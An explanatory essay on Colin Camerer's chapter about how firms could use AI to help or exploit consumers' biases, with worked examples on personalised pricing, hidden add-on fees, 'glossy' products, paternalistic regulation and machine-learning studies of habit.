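# Colin Camerer on how firms could use AI to exploit consumers' biases

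## What Camerer wrote about AI as help and as harm

Behavioral economics studies how people actually choose, including where they choose badly by their own standards. Firms have a commercial interest in this too, and artificial intelligence gives them new ways to pursue it. Software that learns from records of past behavior can predict what a particular customer will look at, buy or put up with. Whether the customer benefits depends on how the firm uses the prediction.

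Colin Camerer is a professor of behavioral finance and economics at the California Institute of Technology, best known for experiments on how people reason in strategic games. He also helped build neuroeconomics, which uses measurements of the brain and body to study economic choice.

A few terms recur from here on. A behavioral bias is a systematic way in which people's choices depart from what would serve their own goals. Limited attention means that people notice and weigh only some of the available options, prices and features. For example, a traveller might compare two air fares but overlook the baggage fee. Present bias means giving extra weight to what happens now, which leads people to later regret or reverse their plans. Someone who meant to start saving this month might put it off until next month, then put it off again. Willingness to pay is the highest price at which a person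 would buy. If Ana would pay up to $80 for a pair of headphones, her willingness to pay is $80, even if she wrongly believes that they cancel noise. Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its buyer minus the price paid. If the headphones really are worth $80 to Ana and she buys them for $50, her consumer surplus is $30.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics*, a chapter in a National Bureau of Economic Research conference volume, Camerer (2019) proposes three ideas, all of which he calls "highly speculative". The first is to use machine learning to search for new variables that affect choice. The second is to understand some common errors in human prediction as the errors that badly done machine learning would make. The third, which takes up less than two pages, is to study how AI in firms and other institutions can "both overcome and exploit human limits".

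### A bionic patch, or malware

In a passage titled "AI Technology as a Bionic Patch, or Malware, for Human Limits", Camerer starts with the question of whether political and economic systems exploit bad choices or help people make good ones, which behavioral economists already spend a lot of time on. AI is relevant because it improves inference about what a person wants and what a person will do. He does not separate these any further, though the difference matters a lot. For example, a seller who can predict only that a dieter will buy a doughnut has learned how to sell doughnuts, but not that the dieter wants to lose weight.

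Camerer's example of help is the recommender system, software that predicts what a person will like and shows that first. It uses the person's past choices and ratings, along with those of many other people, to estimate how much the person would like something they have never tried and may never have heard of. He calls this a "behavioral prosthetic" for limits on attention and memory. Those limits leave people's preferences incomplete, since nobody can rank thousands of films they have not seen. He quotes Netflix data scientists who say that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked over 10 to 20 titles, perhaps three of them in detail. The software therefore has one or two screens to show something worth watching. Netflix also wants members to understand why a title might interest them, which raises questions about how people learn from good and bad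 suggestions and whether they come to trust the company.

The firm's and the member's interests align here, because a member who finds nothing leaves. Camerer does not consider the case where a firm earns more by recommending something people would like less.

Camerer's example of harm is personalised pricing, which means using data about people to charge them different prices for the same product. He argues that if people know a lot about what they want and have a precise willingness to pay, companies will quickly learn to personalise prices too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a shop sells headphones for $50. Ana values them at $80, so she buys a pair and has a surplus of $30. Ben values them at $40 and does not buy. If the shop knew both figures, it could charge Ana $79 and Ben $39. Both would buy, and each would have a surplus of $1. If the headphones cost the shop less than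 $39, it would gain a profitable sale, but the customers' combined surplus would fall from $30 to $2. With different numbers or a competing shop, customers could be better off. Camerer does not work out which case is typical, but he writes that the subject "desperately needs to be studied by industrial economists" who can establish the effects on welfare.

This mechanism can work even if Ana makes no mistake. The customers in the two examples are rather different, since the Netflix member does not know what they want, while the shopper who faces a personalised price knows precisely. So the main harm in the passage is that people who may be choosing perfectly well lose surplus, which is not quite the same as having a bias exploited.

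Camerer connects personalised pricing to consumers' biases in one further sentence. He thinks it will probably hurt creatures of habit and careless shoppers, and benefit savvy ones, who can "hijack the personalization algorithms" and pass for people with a low willingness to pay. He gives no example of either group. Habitual buyers automatically repeat a past choice without comparing the alternatives again, so a seller could presumably infer from their records that a higher price won't send them elsewhere. A savvy buyer might leave a full basket overnight and wait for a discount code. For a worked-out model, Camerer cites Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson's 2006 paper on shrouded attributes, which are costs that the seller hides while the customer is choosing.

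He also doubts that a sense of unfairness will hold firms back for long. He suspects that people can come to accept a wide spread of prices for essentially the same product if the versions differ slightly or the firm can justify the difference as fair, for instance as a subsidy for those who cannot afford the high price. In a footnote, he recalls a joke by Daniel Kahneman and Richard Thaler, two founders of behavioral economics, that a restaurant could get away with charging more on Saturday nights if it hired a mariachi band, even if most diners disliked mariachi.

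In another footnote, Camerer explains the quotation marks in "Artificial Intelligence 'Hurts'", the heading over the pricing example. He uses them to conjecture, "through punctuation", that in many industries the capacity to personalise prices will harm consumer welfare overall, with savvy shoppers gaining less than other consumers lose. He offers no data or model for this conjecture, and it leaves open whether firms gain more than consumers lose. In the conclusion, he writes more firmly that AI can harm consumers by "extracting more surplus than ever before".

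### How firms would come to know so much

All this assumes that a firm can work out what a person would pay. The chapter's first idea provides a way to do this. Camerer does not connect the two himself, but the inference is easy to draw from his material.

Camerer observes that textbook economics explains choices with only prices, information and constraints. Behavioral economists add other variables, such as limited attention or the reference point against which people judge a gain or loss. Camerer proposes letting an algorithm pick from any variables that predict choices, including where people look and their biological state, moods, wealth, personality and genes. He notes in passing that variables which people, firms and governments can control may be of special interest for policy. A seller who controls a variable that predicts purchases could use it to influence what people buy.

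One of his examples is a bargaining experiment he ran with Gideon Nave and Alec Smith. Two players had ten seconds to divide a sum of between $1 and $6, and only one of them knew how large it was. They bargained by moving cursors along a line, and the computer recorded the cursors' positions every 25 milliseconds. An algorithm used only those movements (how far apart the cursors were, how long since the last concession, how large that concession was) to predict whether the talks would fail. It was about as accurate as when it used only the size of the sum, and substantially more accurate when it used both. Camerer then asks whether people can hold back the signals that hurt their bargaining power. His question is about laboratory subjects, but a shopper whose clicks and pauses the seller can see is in much the same position.

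His other example supports the opposite conclusion. Alexander Peysakhovich and Jeffrey Naecker asked 315 people what they would pay for simple gambles, then compared methods of predicting the answers. Machine learning with 175 variables did no better than prospect theory, a standard psychological model of risky choice, with two. The result shows that more variables do not guarantee a better prediction, but it has little bearing on what a firm could learn from a person's browsing history, because all 175 variables were built from the odds and payoffs of the gambles.

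Camerer has since described tools closer to use in retail. In Masters in Business' *Transcript* of an autumn 2024 interview, he explains that serious shoppers look at the price, and back and forth between price and product, far more than people who merely say they would buy. Adding eye-tracking data raised his group's success in predicting real purchases from roughly 42 to 54 percent. Academics would consider this effect modest, he says, but a business might find even a two percent lift in purchases very valuable.

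In the 2025 *Colin Camerer* episode of the podcast Human Centered, Camerer gives an example closer to exploitation. He says software can now predict very accurately which parts of any picture people will look at. He was considering a project that would run several thousand credit-card mailers through such a program to find the order in which people look at the items on them. One could then determine scientifically what font the annual interest rate must appear in for people to notice it. He presents this as a question about disclosure, and adds that the real battleground is in politics and banking. A bank could also use the same program to find a font that people will miss.

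### What the text leaves out, and how it grew

Camerer does not name present bias in the chapter. He also does not mention manipulation or dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make, and he proposes no regulation. He mentions willpower when he defines behavioral economics as the study of natural limits on computation, willpower and self-interest, and again in an aside about how hard it is for an admissions committee to ignore letters of recommendation, but not in the passage on firms. He does describe the idea of present bias in the Human Centered interview, where he explains that bad habits are hard to break because the benefit is immediate (the smell of a pretzel) while the future harm has to be imagined. But he does not connect this with what a firm might do with AI, so the chapter does not support the claim that AI will exploit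 consumers' lack of self-control.

The passage on help and harm began almost as an afterthought. *Artificial intelligence and behavioral economics* (Camerer, 2017), the draft Camerer prepared for the September conference, contained two and a half ideas, and he called this one the "half idea" because it was short. He also admitted in the draft that he had written it in a hurry and was not an expert on AI. Most of the argument was already there: Netflix, personalised prices, the habitual and the savvy shopper, and the conjecture in the footnote. *AI and behavioral economics* (Camerer, 2017), the slides for his talk a week later, covered the first two ideas and left out the one about help and harm.

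In the published chapter, Camerer presents the half idea as the third of three full ideas, with a few small additions. He lists memory as well as attention among the limits that recommenders remedy, asks whether people's sense of fairness will adapt to personalised prices, and gives the example of a subsidy to poorer customers. The line about extracting more surplus than ever before is also new, because the draft had no conclusion yet. He added no evidence, so the change from a half idea to a full one does not show that the case for it had become stronger.

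*Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (Kahneman, 2019) is an edited version of Kahneman's spoken remarks at the conference. He welcomes the first idea but disputes the second, because he thinks the processes behind human overconfidence are quite different from those that produce it in software. He does not address the third idea. Camerer's slides had left it out, which helps to explain the omission, so it should not be read as a verdict on the idea.

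Two of Kahneman's general remarks are still relevant to how firms could use AI to exploit consumers' biases. He holds that most human error is random noise and that bias is blamed too much. People respond differently when they are shown the same thing twice, so he argues that a program that observed a person's choices would make better choices for that person by removing the noise. His evidence is an old finding that a simple equation for predicting a clinician's judgments forecasts the actual outcomes better than the clinician does. He also says it is extremely easy to develop stimuli that people respond to emotionally, such as an expressive, baby-shaped face, and that robots will have such cues. He was thinking of friendly robots that look after the old. A company could use the same cues to sell things, though he does not say so.

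### The helpful side since 2019

Kahneman's program would work well if people's errors were noise, but a noise-free copy of someone's choices would still include consistent errors, such as overspending every weekend.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later proposed "choice engines", AI tools that help consumers who lack information or have behavioral biases avoid choices that would hurt them later. These tools might save people money or time, or protect their health. Because people care about different things, Sunstein wants the advice to be personal and users to be free to ignore it. He also warns that self-interested parties might use choice engines to exploit the biases the engines should correct, and that the AI might have biases of its own.

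Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, give the most developed version of the case that AI can help, which they call "Behavioral Economics 2.0". If D is the choice a person makes, and D′ is the choice they would make after thinking carefully about all the information available at the time, the error is ε = D − D′. A person who saves 3 percent of their pay, but on reflection would save 8 percent, has an error of minus five percentage points. Economists who trust people's choices assume that ε is close to zero. Those who favor nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented, assume that most people err in the same direction, so one nudge suits nearly everybody. According to the paper, traditional recommender systems rely on the assumption that errors average out to zero among similar people, so what people like you chose is a good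 guide to what you should choose.

This limits Camerer's prosthetic. If someone keeps watching episodes until two in the morning and regrets it at seven, a recommender that learns only from viewing records will count the late night as a preference. The ratings people give afterwards, which Camerer includes in his description, could capture some of the regret. Ludwig and colleagues warn that an algorithm that predicts mistaken behavior more accurately may simply amplify the mistakes. They want algorithms that infer what people would want on reflection, but concede that current behavioral theories are too imprecise a basis for them. Economists know that people overweight losses, for example, but not by how much for a given person in a given choice.

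Their alternative is an algorithm that serves as a "thought partner", modeled on the human consultant in the first trial of Save More Tomorrow, a retirement savings program. Of the 315 employees approached, 286 were interested in talking to the consultant. Among those who did, 28 percent raised their savings at once, 56 percent committed to saving more starting with their next pay raise, and 16 percent decided against any increase, whereas a uniform default would have treated them all the same.

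The proposal also covers markets where sellers work against buyers. Ludwig and colleagues write that firms exploit biases and can respond to a fixed rule, such as a mandatory disclosure, by obscuring something else. When regulators required card companies to state the monthly payment that would clear a balance in three years, the rule had minimal effect on what people paid. An algorithm on the consumer's side could adapt to each new trick, as a spam filter does. Ludwig and colleagues call this "adaptive armor". To demonstrate it, they gave two confusing credit-card offers to a large language model, which rewrote them in plain terms with the important information at the top. They "venture" that anyone reading the summary would understand the late fees better. They did not test this on consumers, and the card companies had not written their offers with a language model in mind. The demonstration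 therefore shows that such a tool can be built, but gives little evidence of how well it would work once firms adapted their offers to it.

Camerer's own remarks have mostly been about aids that make up for people's limits. He said on Masters in Business that fine print about fees exploits vulnerabilities in people's ancestral biology, and that people need external tools, "almost like exoskeleton", to cope with things like compound interest. The tools he named were education and advisers.

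Camerer also co-wrote *AI Behavioral Science* (Jackson, Mei and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field with 19 authors. They write that AI could precisely identify an individual's biases, design nudges to match and deliver them at scale, dealing with several biases at once. They present this as a way to help people improve their own behavior. Some pages later, in a short discussion of who builds AI and why, they warn that designers' objectives may differ from society's, and give the example of systems that maximise engagement and emotional response instead of learning and welfare. They also list "opportunities for manipulation" among the drawbacks of AI's capabilities. The 2019 chapter never used the word "manipulation".

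Jackson and colleagues do not connect these points. If both are right, the company best able to learn a user's biases may well be one that makes money from the user's attention, and the same profile would show which reminders would get that user to save and which would get them to spend. The paper has 19 authors, so it is impossible to tell how much of what it says is Camerer's own view.

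## Economic models of sellers who know their customers' mistakes

Camerer's pricing example leaves implicit the difference between taking a buyer's surplus and causing her a net loss. A personalised price can take nearly all of Ana's surplus on her headphones, but as long as she is right about what they are worth to her, she is no worse off than if she had not bought them. If she wrongly believes that they cancel noise, she might pay more than they are worth to her and end up worse off.

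Suppose a product costs $4 to make and sells to everyone for $7. Customer A values it at $10 and is right. Customer B also values it at $10 but will get only $6 of benefit from it. Customer C values it at $5 and is right. At $7, A and B buy and C does not. Now suppose the seller uses software to learn the most each person would pay, and charges exactly that.

| | Real benefit | Highest price they would pay | Surplus at $7 | Surplus at a personal price |
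|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $3 | $0 |
| B | $6 | $10 | −$1 | −$4 |
| C | $5 | $5 | $0 (does not buy) | $0 |
| Seller's profit | | | $6 | $13 |
| Total welfare | | | $8 | $9 |

Total welfare rises by $1, because C now gets a product worth $5 that cost $4 to make. A and B were buying anyway, so their new prices only move money to the seller. But the three customers together go from gaining $2 to losing $4, and B bears all of that loss.

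B was already overpaying by $1 at the uniform price, so a seller can profit from a mistake without knowing about it. Personalised pricing then takes another $3 from B and the same amount from A. A breaks even, while B ends up $4 worse off than if B had bought nothing.

Total welfare can fall too. Imagine a fourth customer, D, who thinks the product is worth $6 but would get only $3 of benefit from it. D does not buy at $7. At a personal price of $6, D buys and loses $3, while the seller makes $2. The sale lowers total welfare by $1, because the product costs $4 to make but is worth only $3 to D.

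### Charging people for their mistakes

In *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023) compare a market where everyone gets the same product at the same price with one where algorithms let sellers treat customers differently. They make the comparison first for consumers who are perfectly informed and rational, then for consumers who lack information, reason imperfectly, or both. They conclude that treating customers differently is generally beneficial in the first case and often harmful in the second. They expect real markets, unlike these theoretical extremes, to contain a mix of consumers.

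Camerer could be right that personalised prices will hurt consumers overall, and Bar-Gill and colleagues could also be right that they are generally beneficial when consumers are rational, if "beneficial" means efficient. Efficiency includes the seller's profit, whereas Camerer's conjecture is about consumers' welfare alone. According to CEME's *‘Algorithmic Harm’ by Oren Bar-Gill and Cass Sunstein*, a review of the book that grew out of the article, price discrimination among sophisticated consumers reduces their surplus while increasing overall efficiency. If we leave B out of the example, A and C's combined surplus likewise falls from $3 to nothing, while total welfare rises from $6 to $7.

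In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers*, Bar-Gill divides willingness to pay into three components: income, interest in the product, and misperceptions and biases. He accepts varying prices with income or interest, since this lets people buy who could not or would not pay the full price. He objects to charging someone more only because they have a greater cognitive bias. For example, the $10 B would pay includes $6 of real benefit and $4 of error, and the personal price charges B for both.

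This is hard to police. A and B would both buy at any price up to $10, so their purchase records may look the same. One of Bar-Gill and Sunstein's proposals is to write limits into the pricing code so that prices can vary with wealth or interest but not with sophistication. Another is to look only at outcomes and start a legal inquiry if less sophisticated consumers pay more. But A and B pay the same price, so a test comparing them would find nothing wrong. The test would work better where sellers charge biased customers more than informed customers who get the same benefit.

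Besides pricing, Bar-Gill and colleagues analyse sellers who target different people with different products, such as ineffective baldness cures or pointless insurance policies. This targeting works better when the seller knows who holds a particular false belief. They think algorithms make the old risk of exploitation much worse by identifying such people individually. They accept that programs on the consumer's side, such as price-comparison apps, can help, but they expect sellers' structural advantages to keep these tools from eliminating the harm. Ludwig and colleagues are more hopeful about their "adaptive armor".

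The 2025 book *Algorithmic Harm* by Bar-Gill and Sunstein calls the two kinds of market "S" and "U", for sophisticated and unsophisticated consumers. It also covers algorithms that enhance people's misperceptions, coordination between sellers' algorithms, and labor and political markets. The example above held B's mistake constant, but if advertising could raise B's estimate from $10 to $12, the seller could charge $12, and B would lose $6 instead of $4. Someone who usually buys carefully might also be vulnerable in certain emotional states. The book cites a leaked Facebook document that reportedly described the company identifying when young users felt stressed, defeated or anxious, and using those states to target advertising.

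This argument includes present bias. In Bar-Gill's example in Harvard Magazine, an algorithm identifies a borrower as present-biased, and the borrower then sees one advertisement after another for floating-rate mortgages that are cheap at first but expensive over the life of the loan. Suppose such a mortgage saves $2,000 in the first two years and costs an extra $3,000 after that. Someone who gives later costs only 60 percent of their full weight will treat the $3,000 as $1,800 and take the loan. They will regret it when the later payments arrive, because the loan leaves them $1,000 worse off.

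In *Q&A with Dr. Cass Sunstein on new book "Algorithmic Harm"*, an interview by CHIBE, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, Sunstein also lists present bias among the weaknesses that personalised algorithms could detect. But his example illustrates optimism, with a company that markets a hair-restoration product to people who think it will work.

*Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* describes an experiment with a large payday lender, a company that makes small, expensive loans for short periods. The least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated how likely they were to borrow again. The other three quarters predicted this correctly on average, although 103 experts had expected the average borrower to be highly overoptimistic. Borrowers who predict correctly may still be present-biased, since they may know that they will give in. But the results suggest that a lender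 hoping to profit from false optimism would have to find the inexperienced minority, and customer data could make that easier.

The CEME reviewer, Akin Akinbusoye, complains that the split between sophisticated and unsophisticated consumers is too simple, because someone can understand one kind of product well and another badly. He adds that emergencies and windfalls also affect what people buy. Bar-Gill and Sunstein say that their labels refer to how likely a mistake is, not to fixed types of people, which answers part of the complaint. In a reply to critics, also titled *Algorithmic Harm*, Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2026) discuss the costs of forbidding personalisation. In the example above, a ban would leave C no worse off, since C gains nothing by paying $5 for a product worth $5, but the seller would lose $1 of profit on that sale.

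### Why a competitor does not come to the rescue

A rival firm might not win B's custom by telling B the truth, even though it apparently could. Gabaix and Laibson (2006) explain why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, which Camerer cites for his remark about savvy shoppers. They model firms that sell a basic product, such as a hotel room, along with add-ons, such as parking, phone calls and room service. A firm can either advertise the add-on's price, at no cost, or hide it.

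Some buyers are myopic and compare room prices without thinking about the add-ons, unless someone draws attention to them. The others are sophisticated and assume that a hidden price is high. They can avoid the add-on with some effort, such as by taking a taxi instead of bringing a car. Firms cannot raise the add-on price indefinitely, because eventually customers will complain or leave, or the firms will reach legal limits.

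Firms can keep hiding the add-on despite competition if the share of myopic buyers exceeds the cost of avoiding the add-on divided by its maximum price (α > e / p̄ in the paper's notation). If avoidance costs $10 and the maximum price is $20, more than 50 percent of buyers must be myopic.

To see why, suppose that 60 percent of guests are myopic, that a room costs the hotel $100 to provide, and that the add-ons cost it nothing. A hotel that charges $20 for add-ons collects this from 60 percent of its guests, or $12 per guest on average. Competition therefore pushes the room price down to $88. A myopic guest pays $108 in total. A sophisticated guest pays $88 and spends effort worth $10 to avoid the add-ons, which is equivalent to paying $98.

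Now a hotel called Transparent opens next door. It charges $100, includes the add-ons, and warns everyone about the other hotel's fees. A myopic guest who hears the warning becomes sophisticated and chooses the other hotel, which costs that guest an effective $98. The warning saves the guest $10 but does not win Transparent a customer. Transparent cannot match the $98 without losing money, since its costs are $100.

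Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". If only 40 percent of guests were myopic, the room would cost $92 and a stay would effectively cost a sophisticated guest $102, so that guest would choose Transparent.

Under this condition, hiding fees can persist but is not always inevitable. With these numbers, if an advertisement would make more than one in six myopic guests aware of the fees, the unaware share would fall below 50 percent, and a market in which every hotel shows its fees would be stable too. Myopic customers also learn, and Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that people pay fewer add-on fees the longer they have been with a bank. Gabaix and Laibson still expect hidden fees to persist, because new customers arrive, old ones forget, and firms invent new things to hide.

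They offer some evidence that the conditions are realistic. In one study they cite, only 3 percent of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine, although the ink would cost ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life. They acknowledge that this ignorance does not prove that firms hid anything. But on Hewlett-Packard's website, the printing cost took more clicks to reach from a printer's home page than any other information about the printer.

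In this model, competition makes the hotels return the money from hidden fees through cheaper rooms, so they make no extra profit. The sophisticated guests benefit at the expense of the myopic ones. Guests also waste an average of $4 each, because 40 percent of them go to $10 of trouble to avoid services that cost nothing to provide.

### What happens if the hotel can tell guests apart

All of this depends on the hotel quoting everyone the same prices. Gabaix and Laibson write that a hotel would like to screen out its sophisticated guests but typically cannot, because those guests can pretend to be myopic. In Camerer's prediction, savvy shoppers instead pass for people who will not pay much. In both cases, these customers benefit because the seller cannot recognise them.

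The paper does not consider sellers who can tell the two types of guest apart, so what follows is an inference from its model. If AI let every hotel do this perfectly, no hotel would offer an $88 room to a guest who will avoid the add-ons, since it would lose $12. Sophisticated guests would instead pay $100 for a room with add-ons included and lose their $2 advantage over Transparent's customers.

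Myopic guests would pay $100 instead of $108, because hotels would compete for them until the room price fell to $80, and add-ons would cost another $20. Nobody would waste effort avoiding add-ons. So if competition is strong and every firm has the same technology, better identification could hurt savvy customers and help myopic ones, the reverse of what Camerer predicts for personalised pricing.

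These assumptions are demanding. If only one hotel had the technology, it could offer myopic guests a room for just under $88, collect the $20 and keep almost $8 per guest. Its rivals would be left with more savvy guests, who avoid the fees, and would have to raise their room prices. Savvy guests would again lose out, but the profit would go to the hotel with the technology rather than to the myopic guests.

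Even with strong competition, low room prices could attract people who would be better off not booking. Someone who values the whole stay at $85 would not book an $88 room, but might book an $80 one and end up paying $100. Savvy guests lose their advantage in both cases. The effect on careless guests depends on who has the data and whether those guests would have booked anyway.

### Products that look better than they are

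Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, model a platform that offers a user one of several products at a time, while the user slowly learns how good each one is. Some products have "glossiness", meaning attributes that make them appear more attractive than they are. The platform uses AI to learn which products are glossy, and can use that knowledge to exploit the user without knowing whether this particular person is unusually biased.

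In Fuqua School of Business' *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, co-author Ali Makhdoumi explains that platforms collect data on what draws consumers to products regardless of quality, and can predict behavior such as impulse buying. His examples of what creates this appeal, or "gloss", include better packaging, hidden costs and exaggerated benefits. Users have to learn a product's quality by using it, so for a while the platform knows something they do not.

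Whether AI helps or harms the user depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, the user soon gives up on a bad product and the platform earns little from it, so the platform earns more by using its knowledge to recommend good ones. The user is then better off than if neither side could tell gloss from quality. If the gloss lasts, the platform can keep profiting from a bad product, and its knowledge harms the user.

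This example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than the model. A good but plain app earns a platform $3 a month, and people keep it for two years, for a total of $72. A poor but glossy app earns $5 a month until the user realizes it is poor. If that takes three months, the glossy app earns $15, and the platform will recommend the good one. If it takes two years, the glossy app earns $120, and the platform will recommend it instead.

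More products can make this worse. Suppose the gloss lasts one year, so a single glossy app brings in $60, less than the good one. With two glossy apps, the platform can offer the second when the user tires of the first, and earn $120 over two years. In the model, too, having more products lets the platform present more low-quality, glossy ones. Makhdoumi calls this "a double whammy". Here a wide choice, which is usually supposed to protect consumers, gives the platform more ways to start again with the same user.

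The result holds only if the platform controls what the user sees, knows more about gloss than the user does, and can profit from bad products while the gloss lasts. The user must also learn slowly and not treat the recommendation itself as a warning. Someone who realized that the platform favored glossy products would discount whatever it showed them.

In my simplified version, the user must also keep coming back after being disappointed. Makhdoumi is unsure that competition between platforms would solve this, since a user who joins several platforms gives each of them data to exploit.

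The result is theoretical, and Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate how long gloss lasts on any real platform. The model helps explain why Netflix looked so benign in Camerer's chapter. Viewers usually notice that a film is bad by the time it ends, but buyers of a bad investment product or supplement might not notice for years.

### A test for regulation

"Regulation for Conservatives" (2003), which Camerer wrote with the economists and legal scholars Samuel Issacharoff, George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, proposed a standard for judging rules that protect people from their own mistakes. Under this standard, "asymmetric paternalism", a rule should greatly help people who make mistakes and do little or no harm to those who don't. Camerer's 2019 chapter on AI does not apply the idea or cite the paper.

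Under the test, a rule is worthwhile if its benefits exceed its costs. The benefits are the share of people who make the mistake times what each of them gains from the rule, plus any change in firms' profits, which may be negative. The costs are the share of people who do not make the mistake times what the rule costs each of them, plus the cost of running the rule.

In the hotel example, suppose a law made every guest aware of the add-on fees, so that everyone paid $100 in total. The myopic 60 percent would each gain $8, the sophisticated 40 percent would each lose $2, and profits would not change. The net gain would be 0.6 × $8 − 0.4 × $2 = $4 per guest, so the law would pass the test if it cost less than that to run.

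The difficulty is getting guests to notice. Gabaix and Laibson doubt that regulators know how to do this, and warn that changing the font size of the fine print will probably not work. The formula also includes the sophisticated guests' $2, which may not deserve any weight, since it came from other people's mistakes.

The 2003 paper's examples include default rules, clearer information and cooling-off periods, which give people a few days to cancel a purchase, such as one from a door-to-door salesman. Buyers who got carried away can cancel, and those who still want the product only have to wait until the sale is final. The paper counts lapses of self-control among the errors that can justify a rule. For example, automatic enrollment in a retirement plan helps people who keep putting off the paperwork, and anyone who does not want to save can opt out.

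A three-day cooling-off period might be long enough for the urge behind an impulse purchase to pass. It would do very little for someone who takes out a floating-rate mortgage that stays cheap for two years, or who buys a product that stays appealing for one.

The main objection to this kind of policy is that people should be free to make their own mistakes. Joshua Wright, a law professor at George Mason University, and a co-author raise this objection to "libertarian paternalism", a closely related approach that tries to steer people while preserving their choices. They argue that behavioral law and economics ignores what the freedom to choose, and therefore to err, contributes to welfare and liberty. They think such policies could reduce both.

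Defenders of asymmetric paternalism reply that the test already limits what regulators may do. Someone who thinks people rarely make mistakes can accept a rule that costs careful people almost nothing, while someone who thinks mistakes are common still has to count the costs. In an article about excessive borrowing, Sunstein adds that preserving choice guards against the government's own errors. I find this reply persuasive for a right to cancel, which leaves buyers with every option they had before. It is weaker for a ban on a type of loan, because the formula has no separate term for the freedom lost.

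## Field evidence on habits and personalised prices

The hotel in Gabaix and Laibson's example could not tell a careless guest from a careful one. For Camerer's prediction about creatures of habit to come true, real sellers would have to recognise habitual customers from their records and find it profitable to charge them more. His later research is about the first of these conditions.

### Reading habits from records

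*What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (2023), by Buyalskaya, Camerer and colleagues, used records that two companies had already collected. The gym chain 24 Hour Fitness supplied over 12 million observations of gym attendance, and Proventix, which makes badges that track whether hospital staff clean their hands, supplied over 40 million of hand-washing.

The researchers fitted a separate model to each person. For a gymgoer, the model could use the day of the week, the month, the days since the last visit and the number of visits in the past week. For a nurse, it could use the time since the shift began, whether the nurse had washed at the last opportunity, and how often colleagues washed in the same room. The method kept only the variables that helped to predict that person's behavior. The researchers then tested each model on the 15 percent or so of the person's records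 that they had held back.

This measures predictability rather than frequency. Someone who goes to the gym every Monday and Thursday is easier to predict than someone who goes twice a week on whichever days they feel like it, though both go equally often. The researchers traced how each person's predictability rose over time and treated the point where it levelled off as when the habit had formed.

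According to Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits*, the gym habit took about six months to form on average, and the hand-washing habit took a few weeks. The gym analysis covered over 30,000 people across four years, and the hospital analysis covered over 3,000 staff across nearly 100 shifts. For 76 percent of the gymgoers, the time since the last visit helped predict the next one, and 69 percent tended to come on the same days of the week.

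The result most relevant to pricing is that more predictable gymgoers responded less to a program designed to get people to the gym more often. Buyalskaya and colleagues connect this with the classic finding that rats which have pressed a lever for food often enough will keep pressing it after the food has become unpleasant. If habitual customers are similarly slow to notice that a product has become worse value, a seller could raise the price and keep them.

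That last step is a guess, because the study did not vary the price of gym membership. People with a fixed routine may have responded weakly simply because they already go as often as their week allows. The habits studied were also exercise and hygiene, which most people would be glad to have, and a habit is a bias only if it leads people away from what they want.

The method also needs a lot of data. The researchers left out gymgoers with fewer than 365 observations and hospital workers with fewer than 1,000. A supermarket with a loyalty card might collect that much on a regular customer, but a shop could not identify a new customer's habits this way.

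### When people stop buying on autopilot

A firm can profit from overcharging a habitual customer only until the customer notices. Camerer's theory of when that happens uses the reward prediction error, the difference between how good an outcome was and how good the person expected it to be. In a talk, *A Neurally-Inspired Model of Habit and its Empirical Implications*, he describes a brain that can choose by habit or by comparing the options. Habit takes over as the errors from a repeated choice shrink toward zero. The person goes back to comparing the options when the average size of the errors exceeds a threshold.

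Suppose a shopper always buys the same tuna for $1.00 and compares brands only when the price differs from what they expect by more than 30 cents. If the price jumps to $1.60, the shopper looks at other brands. If it rises by 10 cents every few months, and the shopper gets used to each new price before the next rise, it can reach $1.60 without the shopper ever comparing brands. The numbers are invented, and the application to pricing is inferred from the theory, but the example suggests that a seller would want to use a customer's records to learn how big a price change that customer will overlook.

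Camerer, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *A neural autopilot theory of habit*, applied the theory to purchases of canned tuna and posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Manufacturers shrank the standard tuna can from six ounces to five, which created a natural experiment. At an unchanged price of $1.20 a can, the smaller size raises the price per ounce from 20 to 24 cents. Shoppers did not choose the change, so their reaction to it can help separate those who buy automatically from those who reconsider.

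In *Comment on: A Neuro-Autopilot Theory of Habit* (2023), the Harvard economist Ariel Pakes discusses a companion paper on tuna by Camerer and four others. He points out that people may buy the same brand again because they are not paying attention or because they like it, and he worries that these unobserved tastes make the estimated effect of price unreliable. A seller faces the same problem and cannot tell from repeat purchases alone whether a customer is inattentive or content.

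Pakes also reads the model as implying that the more often someone has bought a product, the smaller the change needed to make them reconsider, and he asks whether this holds in the data. If it does, a sudden price rise would be riskier with a firm's most habitual customers than with its newer ones, which would count against the prediction that habitual shoppers will suffer most.

In 2018 the Sloan Foundation granted Camerer $308,614 to study how people switch between habit and deliberation. The study focused particularly on differences in price elasticity, which is how strongly purchases respond to a change in price. In *Neural autopilot and context-sensitivity of habits*, Camerer and Li derive predictions about how consumers react to different kinds of changes in price and quality.

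Other researchers have found signs of habit in social media records. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, people who posted more often relied more on habit in the fitted model, and less on the rewards their posts had earned. Platforms hold this kind of data. Camerer's first prediction, that behavioral records can reveal weaknesses, therefore has reasonable support for habits. These studies show that researchers can detect habits, but they don't show that firms exploit them.

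### What personalised prices do to profits and customers

Browsing histories also seem quite useful for predicting what people will pay. In *Approximating Purchase Propensities and Reservation Prices from Broad Consumer Tracking* (2020), Benjamin Shiller, an economist at Brandeis University, used data from when Netflix rented out DVDs by mail to estimate how much personalised prices would have raised its profits. Tailoring prices to demographics such as age and income would have raised profits by about 0.25 percent, compared with about 13 percent if Netflix had also used people's web-browsing histories.

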